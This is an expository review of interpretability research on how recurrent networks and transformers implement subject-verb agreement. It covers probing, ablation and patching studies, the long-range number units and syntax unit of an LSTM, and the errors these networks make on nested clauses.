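# How language models make verbs agree with their subjects: findings from causal interventions

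## Subject-verb agreement and how researchers intervene on a model

Subject-verb agreement is the rule of English grammar that a present-tense verb takes a singular or plural form to match its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". A language model is a program that reads the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. After "The keys to the cabinet", it should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and current models usually do. They learn the rule, or something that resembles it, from large amounts of raw text and store it in millions of unlabeled numbers. Since 2018, researchers have changed or removed parts of such models to find out which of those numbers produce the verb form. They want to know whether a model contains one internal cause that implements the rule or a collection of cues that usually give the same answer.

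### The rule and two shortcuts that resemble it

The verb has to match the head of its subject, which is the central noun of the subject phrase. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the head is "keys". The noun "cabinet" is next to the verb but does not affect its form. Linguists call "cabinet" an attractor, meaning a noun that is between or near the subject and verb and differs from the subject in number.

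A program with no grammar could still get most sentences right. The rule "agree with the nearest noun" works for "the keys are" but fails for "the keys to the cabinet are". The rule "agree with the first noun" handles both, but it fails on "The bankers knew the officer smiles", an example from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018) in which the subject of "smiles" is "officer". In both the cabinet and officer sentences, the first noun is plural and the noun nearest the verb is singular, yet "keys" needs a plural verb and "officer" needs a singular one. No combination of these two cues can get both sentences right. A successful model must also use words such as "to" and "knew", which show how the nouns relate to each other.

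In *Collocational bootstrapping*, Hobbs and McCoy (2026) call the three candidate rules AGREE-SUBJECT, AGREE-RECENT and AGREE-FIRST. They test models on sentences where the last two rules both give the wrong verb form, such as "By the protectors the trader by the teachers trades". The subject can also be far from its verb. In "the girl you met yesterday through her friends thinks", six words separate them, and a speaker could always add more, so a model that looks back over a fixed number of words will eventually miss the subject. Relative clauses can also place one subject-verb pair inside another, creating a nested dependency. In "The farmer that the parents love swims", a reader has to remember that "farmer" is singular while matching "love" to "parents".

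Sentences with attractors are rare in ordinary text, so a model can score well overall without handling them correctly. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) trained a network on only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still predicted the verb's number with an error rate of 4.2%. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned grammar, and researchers concentrate on sentences with attractors.

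### How to score a model

The usual score compares two probabilities. The experimenter gives the model the words before the verb and checks whether P(are) is higher than P(is). Both may be small, because many other words could follow; only the comparison counts. To measure how strongly a model favours one form, researchers take the logarithm of the ratio:

gap = ln [ P(are) / P(is) ]

If "are" has a probability of 0.06 and "is" has 0.02, the ratio is 3 and the gap, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio, is about 1.1. The gap is positive when the plural form is more likely and negative when the singular form is.

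Studies measure agreement in different ways. Marvin and Linzen compare the probabilities of two whole sentences, one grammatical and one not. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds up the probability over a pool of about 1,100 singular and plural verb pairs, so that the result does not depend on "is" and "are" alone. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use minimal pairs, here two sentence beginnings that differ only in the subject's number. They count a pair as correct only if the model chooses the right verb after both. This is stricter than scoring each beginning separately, because a model that always gave "is" a higher probability than "are" would be right on half of the beginnings but on none of the pairs.

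### The behavioural results of 2016 to 2018

The search for mechanisms began with a disagreement about behaviour, involving models that are now only of historical interest. Linzen and colleagues collected about 1.35 million test cases from Wikipedia and trained an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running memory. When trained explicitly to predict whether the verb was singular or plural, it was wrong in 0.83% of cases overall and 17.6% of cases with four attractors between the subject and the verb. A version trained only to predict the next word was wrong in 6.78% of cases overall and did worse than chance on the hardest ones. Even a far larger model from Google was wrong in 28.5% of cases with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that next-word prediction alone does not give a network enough information to learn agreement.

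Two years later, Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a better-tuned LSTM that had also learned only to predict the next word. A model might get "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" right only because it has learned that dogs bark and neighbourhoods do not, so they replaced every content word with a random word of the same grammatical type. In English, accuracy fell modestly, from 81.0% on the original sentences to 74.1% on the nonsense ones, although there were only 41 original sentences. In Italian, the network scored 92.1% on the original sentences and 85.5% on the nonsense ones, compared with 94.5% and 88.4% for human participants.

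Marvin and Linzen then built about 350,000 sentence pairs from templates, most of them on agreement, and tested an LSTM of the same design. It chose the correct verb in 94% of the simplest cases, but in only 57% across a prepositional phrase ("The farmer near the parents smiles") and 50% across an object relative clause ("The farmer that the parents love swims"). People scored 85% on both. When the main subject was plural and the noun inside the relative clause was singular, the network's accuracy was 18%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the network was following the wrong noun. Marvin and Linzen thought their sentences were probably just harder than the ones Gulordava and colleagues had found in annotated text.

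Later models do much better, but the pattern persists. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) found that every recent model it tested favoured the agreeing verb, but that attractors still shifted the predictions, mainly when the subject was singular. Scores like these could come from a rule that sometimes fails or from a good mixture of cues, so researchers had to look inside the models to tell the two apart.

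### Recurrent networks and transformers

A neural network does arithmetic on vectors, which are lists of numbers. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple function. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them in small steps so that the network gives a higher probability to the word that comes next in the training text. Words enter the network as vectors, and words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors.

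A recurrent network reads from left to right and keeps a single vector, the hidden state, which it updates after each word. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (Linzen and Baroni, 2020) explains that this state is a bottleneck because the network has no access to its earlier states. The hidden state must therefore still encode that "keys" is plural after the network has read "to the cabinet". An LSTM is a recurrent network with gates that control how much of the state each new word overwrites. Gulordava and colleagues trained an LSTM with two layers of 650 units.

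A transformer removes the bottleneck. It keeps a separate vector for every word position and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the current vectors, computes something from them and adds the result back, so that the state passed from layer to layer is a running total. Two kinds of component do the computing:

- An attention head copies information between positions. At "cabinet" it assigns a weight to each earlier position and brings in a mixture of what it finds there, with most coming from the positions that have the highest weights.
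- An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector at that position and adds its own contribution. Some studies also use the word "neuron" for a single number in the vector itself.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next word. Pythia-1b, the model that Yao and colleagues examine most closely, is small by current standards. It has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 8,192 MLP neurons, for a total of 128 heads and 131,072 neurons.

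Yao and colleagues list three things that any agreement mechanism must do: recognise and store the subject's number, carry it to the position where the model predicts the verb, and raise the probability of the matching form. A recurrent network carries the number in its hidden state, while a transformer can move it between positions only through attention heads, because an MLP takes input only from its own position.

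### Probing, ablation and patching

An invented example shows how the main methods differ. Suppose a toy model has three internal numbers, A, B and C, and its gap equals 2A + C. A and B are both +1 after "The keys to the cabinet" and both −1 after "The key to the cabinet", while C is 1 in both cases. The gap is 3 for the plural subject and −1 for the singular one, so the model gets both verbs right. B perfectly indicates whether the subject is singular or plural, but it doesn't affect the output.

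The table gives the results for "The keys to the cabinet", where the gap starts at 3.

| Component | Accuracy of a probe | Gap after setting it to zero | Gap after setting it to its average | Gap after patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 100% | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 50% | 2 | 3 | 3 |

A probe is a classifier that a researcher trains to read a property, here the subject's number, from a model's internal state. It succeeds equally on A and B, so it cannot show which one matters. Linzen and Baroni describe the same problem in real networks, citing an experiment by McCoy and colleagues on turning statements into questions. Probes recovered both the auxiliary verb relevant to the task and an irrelevant one, regardless of which the network's behaviour depended on. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues,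 2021) adds that a probe may also learn the task by itself, in which case its success is little evidence about the model.

Ablation removes a component, for example by setting it to zero. Setting A to zero lowers the gap from 3 to 1. On the singular sentence, it raises the gap from −1 to 1, so the toy model gives the wrong verb. Setting a component to zero can be misleading, however. C holds no information about number, but zeroing it still changes the gap, only because the rest of the model relies on C being 1. Setting a component to its average value over many sentences avoids this problem.

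Patching replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another input. If A takes its value from the singular sentence, the gap becomes −1, as it is for that sentence. The toy model now scores "is" higher than "are", even though the input still contains "keys". Finlayson and colleagues use "indirect effect" to mean the change caused by swapping a component's value while holding the input fixed.

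For real models Yao and colleagues turn the two interventions into scores:

necessity = (original gap − gap after averaging) / original gap

sufficiency = (original gap − gap after patching) / (original gap − gap on the other sentence)

In the toy model, the sufficiency of A is (3 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 1, and that of B and C is 0. The necessity of A is only 2/3 on the plural sentence, because C still pushes the model towards "are". If we measure the gap in favour of the correct verb for each sentence, the mean gap over both sentences falls from 2 to 0, so the necessity of A is 1.

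Patching needs input pairs that line up word for word. *Beyond Patching* still takes its sentences from Marvin and Linzen's templates and changes only the head noun, as in "The song the ministers admire" and "The songs the ministers admire". Any difference inside the model therefore comes from the subject's number.

### One state or several cues

The first hypothesis is that the model has a rule-implementing cause, a single internal state that takes one value whenever the structural subject is singular and another whenever it is plural, whatever other nouns the sentence contains. This state also determines the verb form, so switching its value switches the verb between singular and plural in every construction and with every noun and verb. The requirement of a common cause comes from the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies, who asked what it takes for a speaker to know a rule tacitly,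 without being able to state it. On their account, a speaker who follows a rule knows it tacitly only if a single underlying state causally explains all the behaviour that falls under the rule.

The rival hypothesis is that the model combines several signals to choose the verb form: the number of the nearest noun, the number of the first noun, the nouns that often accompany a given verb, and the general frequency of each verb form. Each signal usually favors the correct form, and the combination does so more often than any one of them, but no single state does what the first hypothesis requires. The number of units involved does not show which hypothesis is right, because a single state may be a pattern across thousands of units, and a single neuron may carry only the number of the last noun.

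Researchers can distinguish the hypotheses by testing whether different constructions share components, whether sentence structure or word order controls those components, and whether the components work for all words, and by examining what errors the model makes.

To test whether different constructions share a mechanism, researchers find the components that matter in one construction and intervene on them in another. If a single internal state controls agreement in all of them, the components that determine the verb's number after "The keys to the cabinet" should also determine it after "The keys that the man lost". *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) reports overlapping sets of units for several kinds of agreement in seven models. Overlap alone is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a unit that tracked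 the nearest noun rather than the subject would also appear in every construction.

It therefore matters what sets the component's value. Linzen and colleagues compared beginnings such as "The toys of the boy" and "The toys that the boy". Both have the same nouns in the same order, but the next verb must agree with "toys" in the first and "boy" in the second. One unit in their network kept tracking the first noun in the "of" version and switched to the second noun after "that", as grammar requires. When they lengthened the phrase, however, the effect of "that" faded. The network's error rate was 9.9% across relative clauses with "that" or a similar word and 25% across those without one, which suggests that it used the word as a cue to the structure. These findings come from observing the network, without intervening on the unit.

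A general agreement rule should not depend on the particular words in a sentence, but the accuracy of Marvin and Linzen's LSTM varied by verb even in the simplest sentences, from 100% for "is" and "are" to 60% for "swims". *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* (2026) replaces real subjects with the invented nouns "wug" and "wugs", with up to three attractors before the verb. Hobbs and McCoy controlled the training text as well. They trained small transformers on artificial sentences in which all nouns had the same number, so that all three candidate rules fitted every example, and they varied how closely each verb was tied to particular subjects. The models failed on sentences with attractors when the pairings were nearly random, and on unseen noun-verb pairs when the pairings were nearly fixed. Between these extremes, they handled both with almost perfect accuracy. The same architecture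 can therefore learn quite different solutions depending on the statistics of its training text.

A model's errors can help show whether it relies on a cue, because cues fail in predictable places. A model that made verbs agree with the nearest noun would err exactly when that noun and the subject differ in number, and the wrong verb would match the noun, as the 18% above illustrates. But people make these attraction errors too, so a few of them don't rule out that the model follows an underlying rule.

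The evidence may also support something between the two hypotheses. A model could have two mechanisms that are both sensitive to structure. Finlayson and colleagues report two such mechanisms in GPT-2 and Transformer-XL, one of which operates only when the subject and verb are adjacent, and a single one in XLNet. A model could also combine a rule-like mechanism with a cue. *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models* (Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2019) reports some units that hold the subject's number over long distances and others that only track the number of the last noun.

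A model might use a single internal state to record whether the subject is singular or plural, but set that state from cues. This case is the hardest to recognise. Patching the state would change the verb's number in every construction, which would seem to support the first hypothesis, but the state would hold the wrong number whenever the cues pointed to the wrong noun. To detect this, an experimenter has to trace how the model sets the state as well as how it uses it.

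## Two number units and a syntax unit in a recurrent network

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) made an early attempt to change a model's choice of verb by using a probe to alter its internal state. The model was an English LSTM that Gulordava and colleagues had trained on about 80 million words of Wikipedia and made public. Several later studies used the same network.

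Each unit of an LSTM has a memory cell, whose value it keeps from one word to the next, and a hidden value, which it sends to other units and to the output. Three gates, each with a value between 0 and 1, control what enters the memory, what stays there and what leaves it. Giulianelli and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of these five quantities in both layers to predict whether the sentence's verb was singular or plural. The memory cells of the second layer were the most informative. Probes on them were right 91% of the time in sentences where the network got the verb right, and 65% of the time where it got the verb wrong.

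They then trained one probe per word position and tested it at all the other positions. Probes trained on the words between the subject and the verb worked at one another's positions but poorly at the subject and the verb, and probes trained at the subject or the verb worked poorly on the words between. The network therefore seems to change how it stores number soon after reading the subject. In sentences that ended with the wrong verb, the probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any attractor appeared.

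That was where Giulianelli and colleagues intervened. They stopped the network after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the right answer, and shifted the state slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error:

new state = old state − 0.5 × gradient of the probe's error

The gradient gives, for each value in the state, how fast the error grows as that value increases. After this one correction, the network processed the rest of the sentence without further intervention. For "An official estimate issued in 2003", the network originally scored "suggest" just above "suggests" (−5.70 against −5.75). After the correction, "suggests" scored −5.69 and "suggest" scored −6.44. Accuracy on Gulordava and colleagues' test rose from 78.1% to 85.4% for the original sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% for the nonsense ones.

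The correction produced only three more correct verbs in the 41 original sentences and 18 more in the 369 nonsense sentences, so the gain is smaller than it looks. The method also requires knowing the right answer in advance. The result still shows that the information the probe reads affects the verb, but not which units matter, because the correction changed the memory cells and hidden values of both layers together.

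### Removing one unit at a time

Lakretz and colleagues searched the same network for individual units that affect agreement. They set each of its 1,300 units to zero, one at a time, and measured agreement again. Their sentences came from seven templates, ranging from "the boy greets the guy" to "the boy near the car kindly greets the guy", with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. They drew the words from small pools, such as 20 nouns and 15 verbs, chosen so that no combination would be odd in meaning.

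Units 776 and 988 had far larger effects than any other unit. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs for some of the templates. A dash means accuracy fell by less than ten points.

| Words before the verb | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys | 100 | – | – |
| The boy | 100 | – | – |
| The boys openly and deliberately | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately | 98.7 | – | 82.0 |
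| The boys near the cars | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boys near the car | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boy near the cars | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car kindly | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |

Removing unit 776 leaves the network no better than guessing on plural subjects with a singular attractor, and removing unit 988 leaves it little better than guessing on singular subjects with a plural attractor. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call 776 the plural unit and 988 the singular unit, and call both long-range number units. Removing either unit makes little difference when the verb follows the subject directly or after one or two adverbs.

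The network also depends on these units when there is no attractor. Accuracy falls after "openly and deliberately", where there is no second noun, so distance matters too. It also falls after "The boys near the cars", although the nearest noun there would give the right answer.

Removing the plural unit cut accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3% on the natural Wikipedia sentences that Linzen and colleagues had collected, while removing the singular unit had no comparable effect. A study that used only natural text would therefore have missed the singular unit.

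Large language models have not shown such extreme concentration. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested seven of these models by ablating the 1% of units most responsive to a given grammatical phenomenon. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61%, compared with 1.68% for random units. This is only a rough comparison with the recurrent network, because the average covers 67 phenomena, only some of which involve agreement.

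### How the gates protect the number of "boys"

Ablation shows that the network needs the two units but not how they work. For that, Lakretz and colleagues followed the gates through the sentence. At each word t, an LSTM unit updates its memory C and its hidden value h as follows:

C(t) = f(t) × C(t−1) + i(t) × c(t)

h(t) = o(t) × tanh C(t)

The forget gate f keeps the old memory when its value is 1 and erases it when its value is 0, so its name is misleading: a higher value means less forgetting. The unit computes a candidate c, a new value between −1 and 1, from the current word and the previous state, and the input gate i controls how much of c is added to the memory. The function tanh then maps the memory to a value between −1 and 1, and the output gate o controls how much of the result reaches the rest of the network.

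The next table tracks the plural unit through "the boys near the car". The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Lakretz and colleagues found.

| Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| boys | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| near | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.88 |
| the | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.88 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.88 |

At "boys", the forget gate clears the unit's previous value, and the open input gate lets in a negative value, which is how this unit encodes a plural subject. Afterward, the forget gate stays near 1 and the input gate closes. The word "car" produces a candidate of the opposite sign, but the closed input gate keeps it out of the memory. If the input gate had been open, the memory would have gone to −0.88 + 0.9 = 0.02, and the unit would have lost the number of "boys".

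The network has to predict the verb right after reading "car", so the output gate opens there. The hidden value is tanh(−0.88), or about −0.71. The unit has negative weights to plural verbs and positive weights to singular verbs. With weights of −2 and 2, it would add about 1.4 to the score of "greet" and subtract about 1.4 from the score of "greets".

The singular unit does the same for singular subjects. When the subject is "boys", this unit clears its memory and keeps its input gate shut, so it stays near zero.

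In the real network, the input gate does not close completely at the word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculate that the delay helps with compound nouns. In "the car doors", for instance, the network must still be able to take the subject's number from "doors" after reading "car".

### What opens and shuts the gates

A gate that closes at the right moment needs some signal that the verb is still to come. Each gate computes its value from the incoming vector x and from the hidden values of its layer after the previous word. For the forget gate:

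f(t) = σ( W × x(t) + V × h(t−1) + b )

W and V are learned weights, b is a constant, and the function σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. For example, σ(4) is about 0.98 and σ(−4) is about 0.02. A unit with a large weight in V can therefore hold another unit's gate open or shut for as long as the first unit stays active.

Lakretz and colleagues searched for units of this kind by decoding the depth of the syntactic tree, measured as the number of phrases still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count rises from 1 at "Ten" to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are". Depth normally grows with position in the sentence, so a probe could predict it just by counting words. To prevent this, they selected 4,033 word positions at which depth and position varied independently. A linear regression on the hidden values of all units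 then explained 85% of the variance in depth in held-out sentences.

A few units had exceptionally large weights in this regression, and Lakretz and colleagues call them syntax units. Removing all of them at once hurt agreement across an interfering noun significantly more than removing random groups of the same size, though the effect was only marginal for "The boys near the car" (p = 0.052). The syntax units therefore have a causal role as a group, but this ablation does not isolate what each one does.

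Only unit 1150's behavior was easy to interpret. Its activity starts rising at the subject, stays high until the verb, and then drops abruptly. The pattern holds when the subject and verb are separated by two adverbs, a prepositional phrase, a relative clause with its own verb, or a stretch containing two other nouns and two other verbs.

The weights from unit 1150 to the number units are consistent with it controlling when they keep or replace a stored value. Lakretz and colleagues compared these weights with all the other incoming weights, after scaling each by the sending unit's maximum activity. The weights to the forget gates of units 776 and 988 are 8.1 and 11.2 standard deviations above the average, and those to the input gates are 16.2 and 7.2 standard deviations below it. While unit 1150 is positive, it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which helps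 the number units hold the subject's number until the verb. When it turns negative after the verb, it pushes the gates in the opposite directions, and the number units can take in a new value.

The two number units also suppress each other. The weights between them are positive, but both units have negative values when active, so each pushes the other's gates towards 0.

This account of unit 1150 is based on its activity and weights, and the ablation results give some reason for caution. The ablations covered all 1,300 units, including unit 1150, but only removing unit 776 or 988 consistently brought performance close to chance. If the gates depended on unit 1150 alone, removing it should have let attractors overwrite the number of both singular and plural subjects. Either other units can also control the gates, or unit 1150's large weights matter less than they appear to. A direct test would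 set unit 1150 to its end-of-dependency value in the middle of "the boys near the car" and check whether the number of "car" then overwrites that of "boys" in the plural unit.

### Ten units that follow the last noun

The network still gets easy sentences right without its two long-range units, so it must also keep the subject's number somewhere else. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the memory cells of all the other units at the subject, then tested it on later words in sentences with an attractor. They scored it by the area under the curve, which is 1 for perfect separation of singular from plural, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a classifier that is always wrong. The score stayed fairly high up to the second "the" and fell to zero around the attractor. The other units had therefore switched to the attractor's number, since a faded signal would have given 0.5.

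Ten units in the second layer, which Lakretz and colleagues call short-range number units, account for at least part of this. Like the long-range units, they have opposite weights to singular and plural verbs, but each switches to the new number when another noun arrives. Ablating all ten significantly reduced accuracy on the easy sentences compared with ablating 1,000 random groups of ten, so the evidence for their role is causal and not just from decoding.

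The output layer adds up the contributions of all units. After "The boys near the car", the plural unit raises the score of "greet" while the short-range units raise the score of "greets", and the network's choice depends on which effect is larger. Lakretz and colleagues observed that the long-range units almost always encoded the correct number, even in sentences where the network chose the wrong verb. They suggest that the short-range units may have outweighed the long-range ones, but they describe the observation as qualitative and leave the question of how the two groups interact to later work.

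*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) reports a similar result for a network trained to restore missing suffixes in Basque. The network's state largely contained the information needed for the correct suffix even when it produced a wrong one. In both cases, a wrong output does not mean that the network failed to identify the structure.

### A check by another method

In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) studied the same network and templates without starting from ablation. They averaged the vectors for "boy" and "boys" to get a noun with neutral number. Then they moved the subject's vector gradually from this midpoint to its real value and measured how much the movement changed the score of the correct verb relative to the wrong one. The chain rule of calculus splits that effect into one contribution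 for each route through the gates from the noun to the verb.

There are 16 such routes when the verb directly follows the subject and 6,946 when a phrase like "near the car" separates them. In every construction, the same route made the largest positive contribution. It runs from the memory of the first layer into the memory of the second, stays there from word to word, and leaves at the verb. When Lu and colleagues divided the second-layer part of this route among the layer's 650 units, two stood out. They are numbers 125 and 337, counting from zero within the second layer, or units 776 and 988 of the whole network.

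Two methods based on different principles thus identify the same units but lead to different conclusions about what the units do. Lu and colleagues find each unit influential for both singular and plural subjects, in simple and long sentences. They suspect that zeroing the units gave misleading results, because a value of zero need not be neutral.

The gate dynamics support them on the first point. The singular unit is negative after "boy" and near zero after "boys". Setting it to zero therefore removes the signal for "boy" but changes little for "boys". On simple sentences the two results are compatible, since a unit can influence the verb and still be dispensable when other units carry the same information.

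Lu and colleagues also tested the routes by intervention, replacing gate values with their averages instead of zeros. Removing the subject's main route reduced accuracy across a prepositional phrase to 51%, about chance. Keeping that route and averaging everything else gave 70%, compared with 87% for the intact network. The route is necessary but not sufficient, and it carries only 5% to 10% of the positive influence in these sentences. Lu and colleagues call the overall contribution of the other routes insignificant by comparison, which is hard to reconcile with the 17-point drop in accuracy when those routes were averaged.

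An attractor's influence followed the same kind of route as a subject's, but its effect was weaker and in the opposite direction. Removing the attractor's route raised accuracy from 87% to 93%. This complicates the division of labour that Lakretz and colleagues propose, because the attractor's influence also passes through units 776 and 988. Their gates evidently reduce interference without blocking it completely.

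### The singular default

A third study of the same network found a bias toward singular verbs that neither of these methods would easily reveal. In *Analysing Neural Language Models*, Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019) split every internal value into a part that comes from chosen words and a part that comes from everything else, including the constants b in the gate equations. When they kept only what the constants contributed, the network preferred singular verbs almost everywhere. It was right on 98.8% of sentences like "The boy near the cars" and on none like "The boys near the car".

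They then kept only the subject's contribution and left out its interactions with the constants. Accuracy was 100% for plural subjects with a singular attractor but only 60.5% for singular subjects with a plural one. The model needs evidence from a plural noun to predict a plural verb, but it can predict a singular verb partly from a default built into its weights.

Frequency does not explain this default, because the plural forms of the test verbs were more than five times as common in the training text as the singular ones. Lakretz and colleagues had suggested that the network finds singular subjects harder because it falls back on the more frequent plural form. Jumelet and colleagues do find a bias towards plural verbs in the constants of the output layer, but the recurrent layers favour singular verbs. A correct singular verb is therefore weaker evidence than a correct plural one that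 the network has tracked the subject's number.

### How far the mechanism follows grammar

Lakretz and colleagues conclude that superficial shortcuts cannot entirely explain agreement in an LSTM and that the network has, "to some extent", learned to use syntactic structure. The qualification matters because their ablation experiments do not rule out one shortcut. In all seven templates the subject is the first noun, so "agree with the first noun" would give the right verb every time. The researchers excluded agreement across relative clauses from the ablation tests because such clauses contain a second agreement. Unit 1150 does keep its pattern across relative clauses, but the subject is the first noun in those sentences too.

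*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) reports better evidence against a first-noun rule, from the Italian counterpart of the English network. In sentences like "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows", the Italian network's main number unit returned to baseline after "says" and then stored the number of "friend". A unit that stored only the first noun's number would have kept that of "son".

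In the same study, Lakretz, Hupkes and their co-workers trained 19 more Italian networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Of the 20 networks, 19 developed number units with the same gate pattern, so these units were not specific to one training run. Seven of those 19 networks used a single unit for both numbers, positive for one and negative for the other. In every network, removing fewer than four units brought accuracy on plural subjects with a singular attractor down to chance. Removing more pushed it below chance, as a singular default would. They did not search for syntax units in Italian, so the replication covers the storage of number but not the control of the gates.

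The long-range units come closer to a rule than a simple cue does. They keep the subject's number across intervening nouns and, at least in Italian, discard it at the right verb. But they do not determine the verb form in every construction, as they would have to if they implemented the rule. The network can do without them when the subject and verb are close together, and when an attractor intervenes, the short-range units favour the wrong verb form. The network's behaviour results from a mechanism that follows structure, another that follows the last noun, and a default.

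Finlayson and colleagues report two mechanisms in GPT-2 and Transformer-XL that show a comparable split between adjacent and distant agreement. In Pythia-1b, another transformer, Yao and colleagues attribute moving number information to a single attention head.

A number unit's input gate stays shut until the main verb, so the unit cannot store the number of a second subject in the meantime. The network should therefore fail when another long dependency begins before the first has ended.

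## Nested clauses and the limits of the number units

In the sentence "The boys that the father under the tree watches know the farmers", the outer subject "boys" takes the verb "know", and the inner subject "father" takes "watches". Between "father" and "watches", the network has to store the number of both subjects because neither verb has appeared yet.

The English network has both a plural unit and a singular unit, but it cannot store "father" in the singular unit while the plural unit holds "boys", because the input gates of both units stay shut while the first dependency is open. Even if the singular unit did store "father", the plural unit would favour the plural form at both verbs and the singular unit would favour the singular form at both, since neither records which noun belongs to which verb.

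That leaves the short-range units, which track the number of the most recent noun or verb. The table shows the number each group of units should hold just before a verb.

| Words before the verb | Long-range units | Short-range units | Correct verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boys that the father | plural | singular | watches |
| The boys that the father under the tree | plural | singular | watches |
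| The boys that the father under the trees | plural | plural | watches |
| The boys that the father under the tree watches | plural | singular | know |

In the second row, the short-range units favour "watches" only because "tree" is also singular. In the third row, both groups favour the wrong form, "watch". The long-range units still favour the right form at the outer verb. The network should therefore do better on the outer verb than on the inner one, even though the outer subject is further from its verb. Lakretz, Dehaene and King (2020), in *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?*, proposed that people would also make more errors on the inner verb.

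### The same storage in Italian and for gender

Lakretz and colleagues tested the prediction on Gulordava's Italian network, in the study that also replicated the number units. The Italian network handles nested sentences better than the English one. English also complicates the test because a plural verb looks like the infinitive and often like a noun, so the plural form is much more common in text than the singular.

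The most important number unit in the Italian network is unit 815, which is positive for plural subjects and negative for singular ones. Removing it lowered accuracy from 94% to 75% for plural subjects with a singular attractor, and from 98% to 95% for singular subjects with a plural one. These effects are smaller than in English because a few other units also help store the number. In principle, one of them could store the inner subject's number while unit 815 stores the outer subject's. However, the second most important unit also stores the outer subject's number across a nested clause, less reliably than unit 815, and the third does not clearly store a number across the clause.

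Italian adjectives also agree with the subject in gender, as in "Il ragazzo accanto alla donna è basso" ("The boy next to the woman is short"), where "basso" is masculine. Lakretz and colleagues found that the networks had developed a similar store for gender, independently of the one for number. Across 20 networks, removing the three most influential units lowered average accuracy to near chance, at 56% for masculine subjects with a feminine attractor and 52% for the reverse. Unlike number, gender had no default value.

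### Four kinds of sentence

The predicted failure requires both dependencies to be long and open at the same time. Lakretz and colleagues varied these conditions separately, using 4,096 sentences of each of four types. In the successive types, the first verb comes before the second subject, so the number unit can clear its memory in between. In the nested types, the second subject and its verb come between the first subject and its verb. Both kinds have a short and a long version, where length refers only to the distance between the second subject and its verb.

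| Type | Example in translation | Prediction for the second subject's verb | Result when the two subjects differ in number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | good | almost no errors |
| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | good | almost no errors |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | none | many errors, but better than chance |
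| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | poor | worse than chance |

Lakretz and colleagues made no prediction for the short nested type because they did not know how well the short-range units could replace the long-range ones. The short-range units helped, but many errors remained.

The network did better than chance on the outer verb in both types of nested sentence, but made more errors on it than in the successive sentences. Consistent with the explanation, unit 815 kept the outer subject's number through the inner subject and inner verb of nested sentences, even when both had the opposite number. When the two subjects differed in number, the network made more errors on both verbs. The increase was larger on the inner verb, and larger still when the inner dependency was long.

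### Why below chance is more informative than chance

An accuracy of 50% on the inner verb would suggest that the network had lost the inner subject's number and was guessing. An accuracy well below 50% means that it is consistently using the wrong number.

Suppose a network always gave the inner verb the number of the outer subject. It would be right when the two subjects had the same number and wrong when they didn't. On a test set split evenly between the two cases, it would score 50%, the same as a network that guessed. Researchers could detect the rule only by scoring the two cases separately.

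A fixed preference for one verb form can also push accuracy below 50%, but only in sentences that need the other form. Such a preference cannot explain the English recurrent network's errors, because its accuracy in the long nested type fell below 50% both when a singular inner subject stood among plural nouns and when a plural inner subject stood among singular ones.

In those sentences, however, the attractor next to the inner verb has the same number as the outer subject, so either noun could have caused the error. Lakretz and colleagues attribute the Italian network's errors to the outer subject, because the long-range unit still holds that subject's number at the inner verb. This is plausible, but their ablations used only sentences with one dependency. A more direct test would remove unit 815 just before the inner verb of a nested sentence. If the number stored in the unit causes the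 error, accuracy on that verb should rise.

The result also limits what we can infer about a grammatical rule from the long-range units. A mechanism that implemented the rule would hold the number of "father" at "watches" and the number of "boys" at "know", but unit 815 holds the number of "boys" at both verbs. Lakretz and colleagues conclude that the network does not process nested clauses recursively, meaning it does not repeat the same procedure at each level of nesting. It handles one level by combining two different mechanisms.

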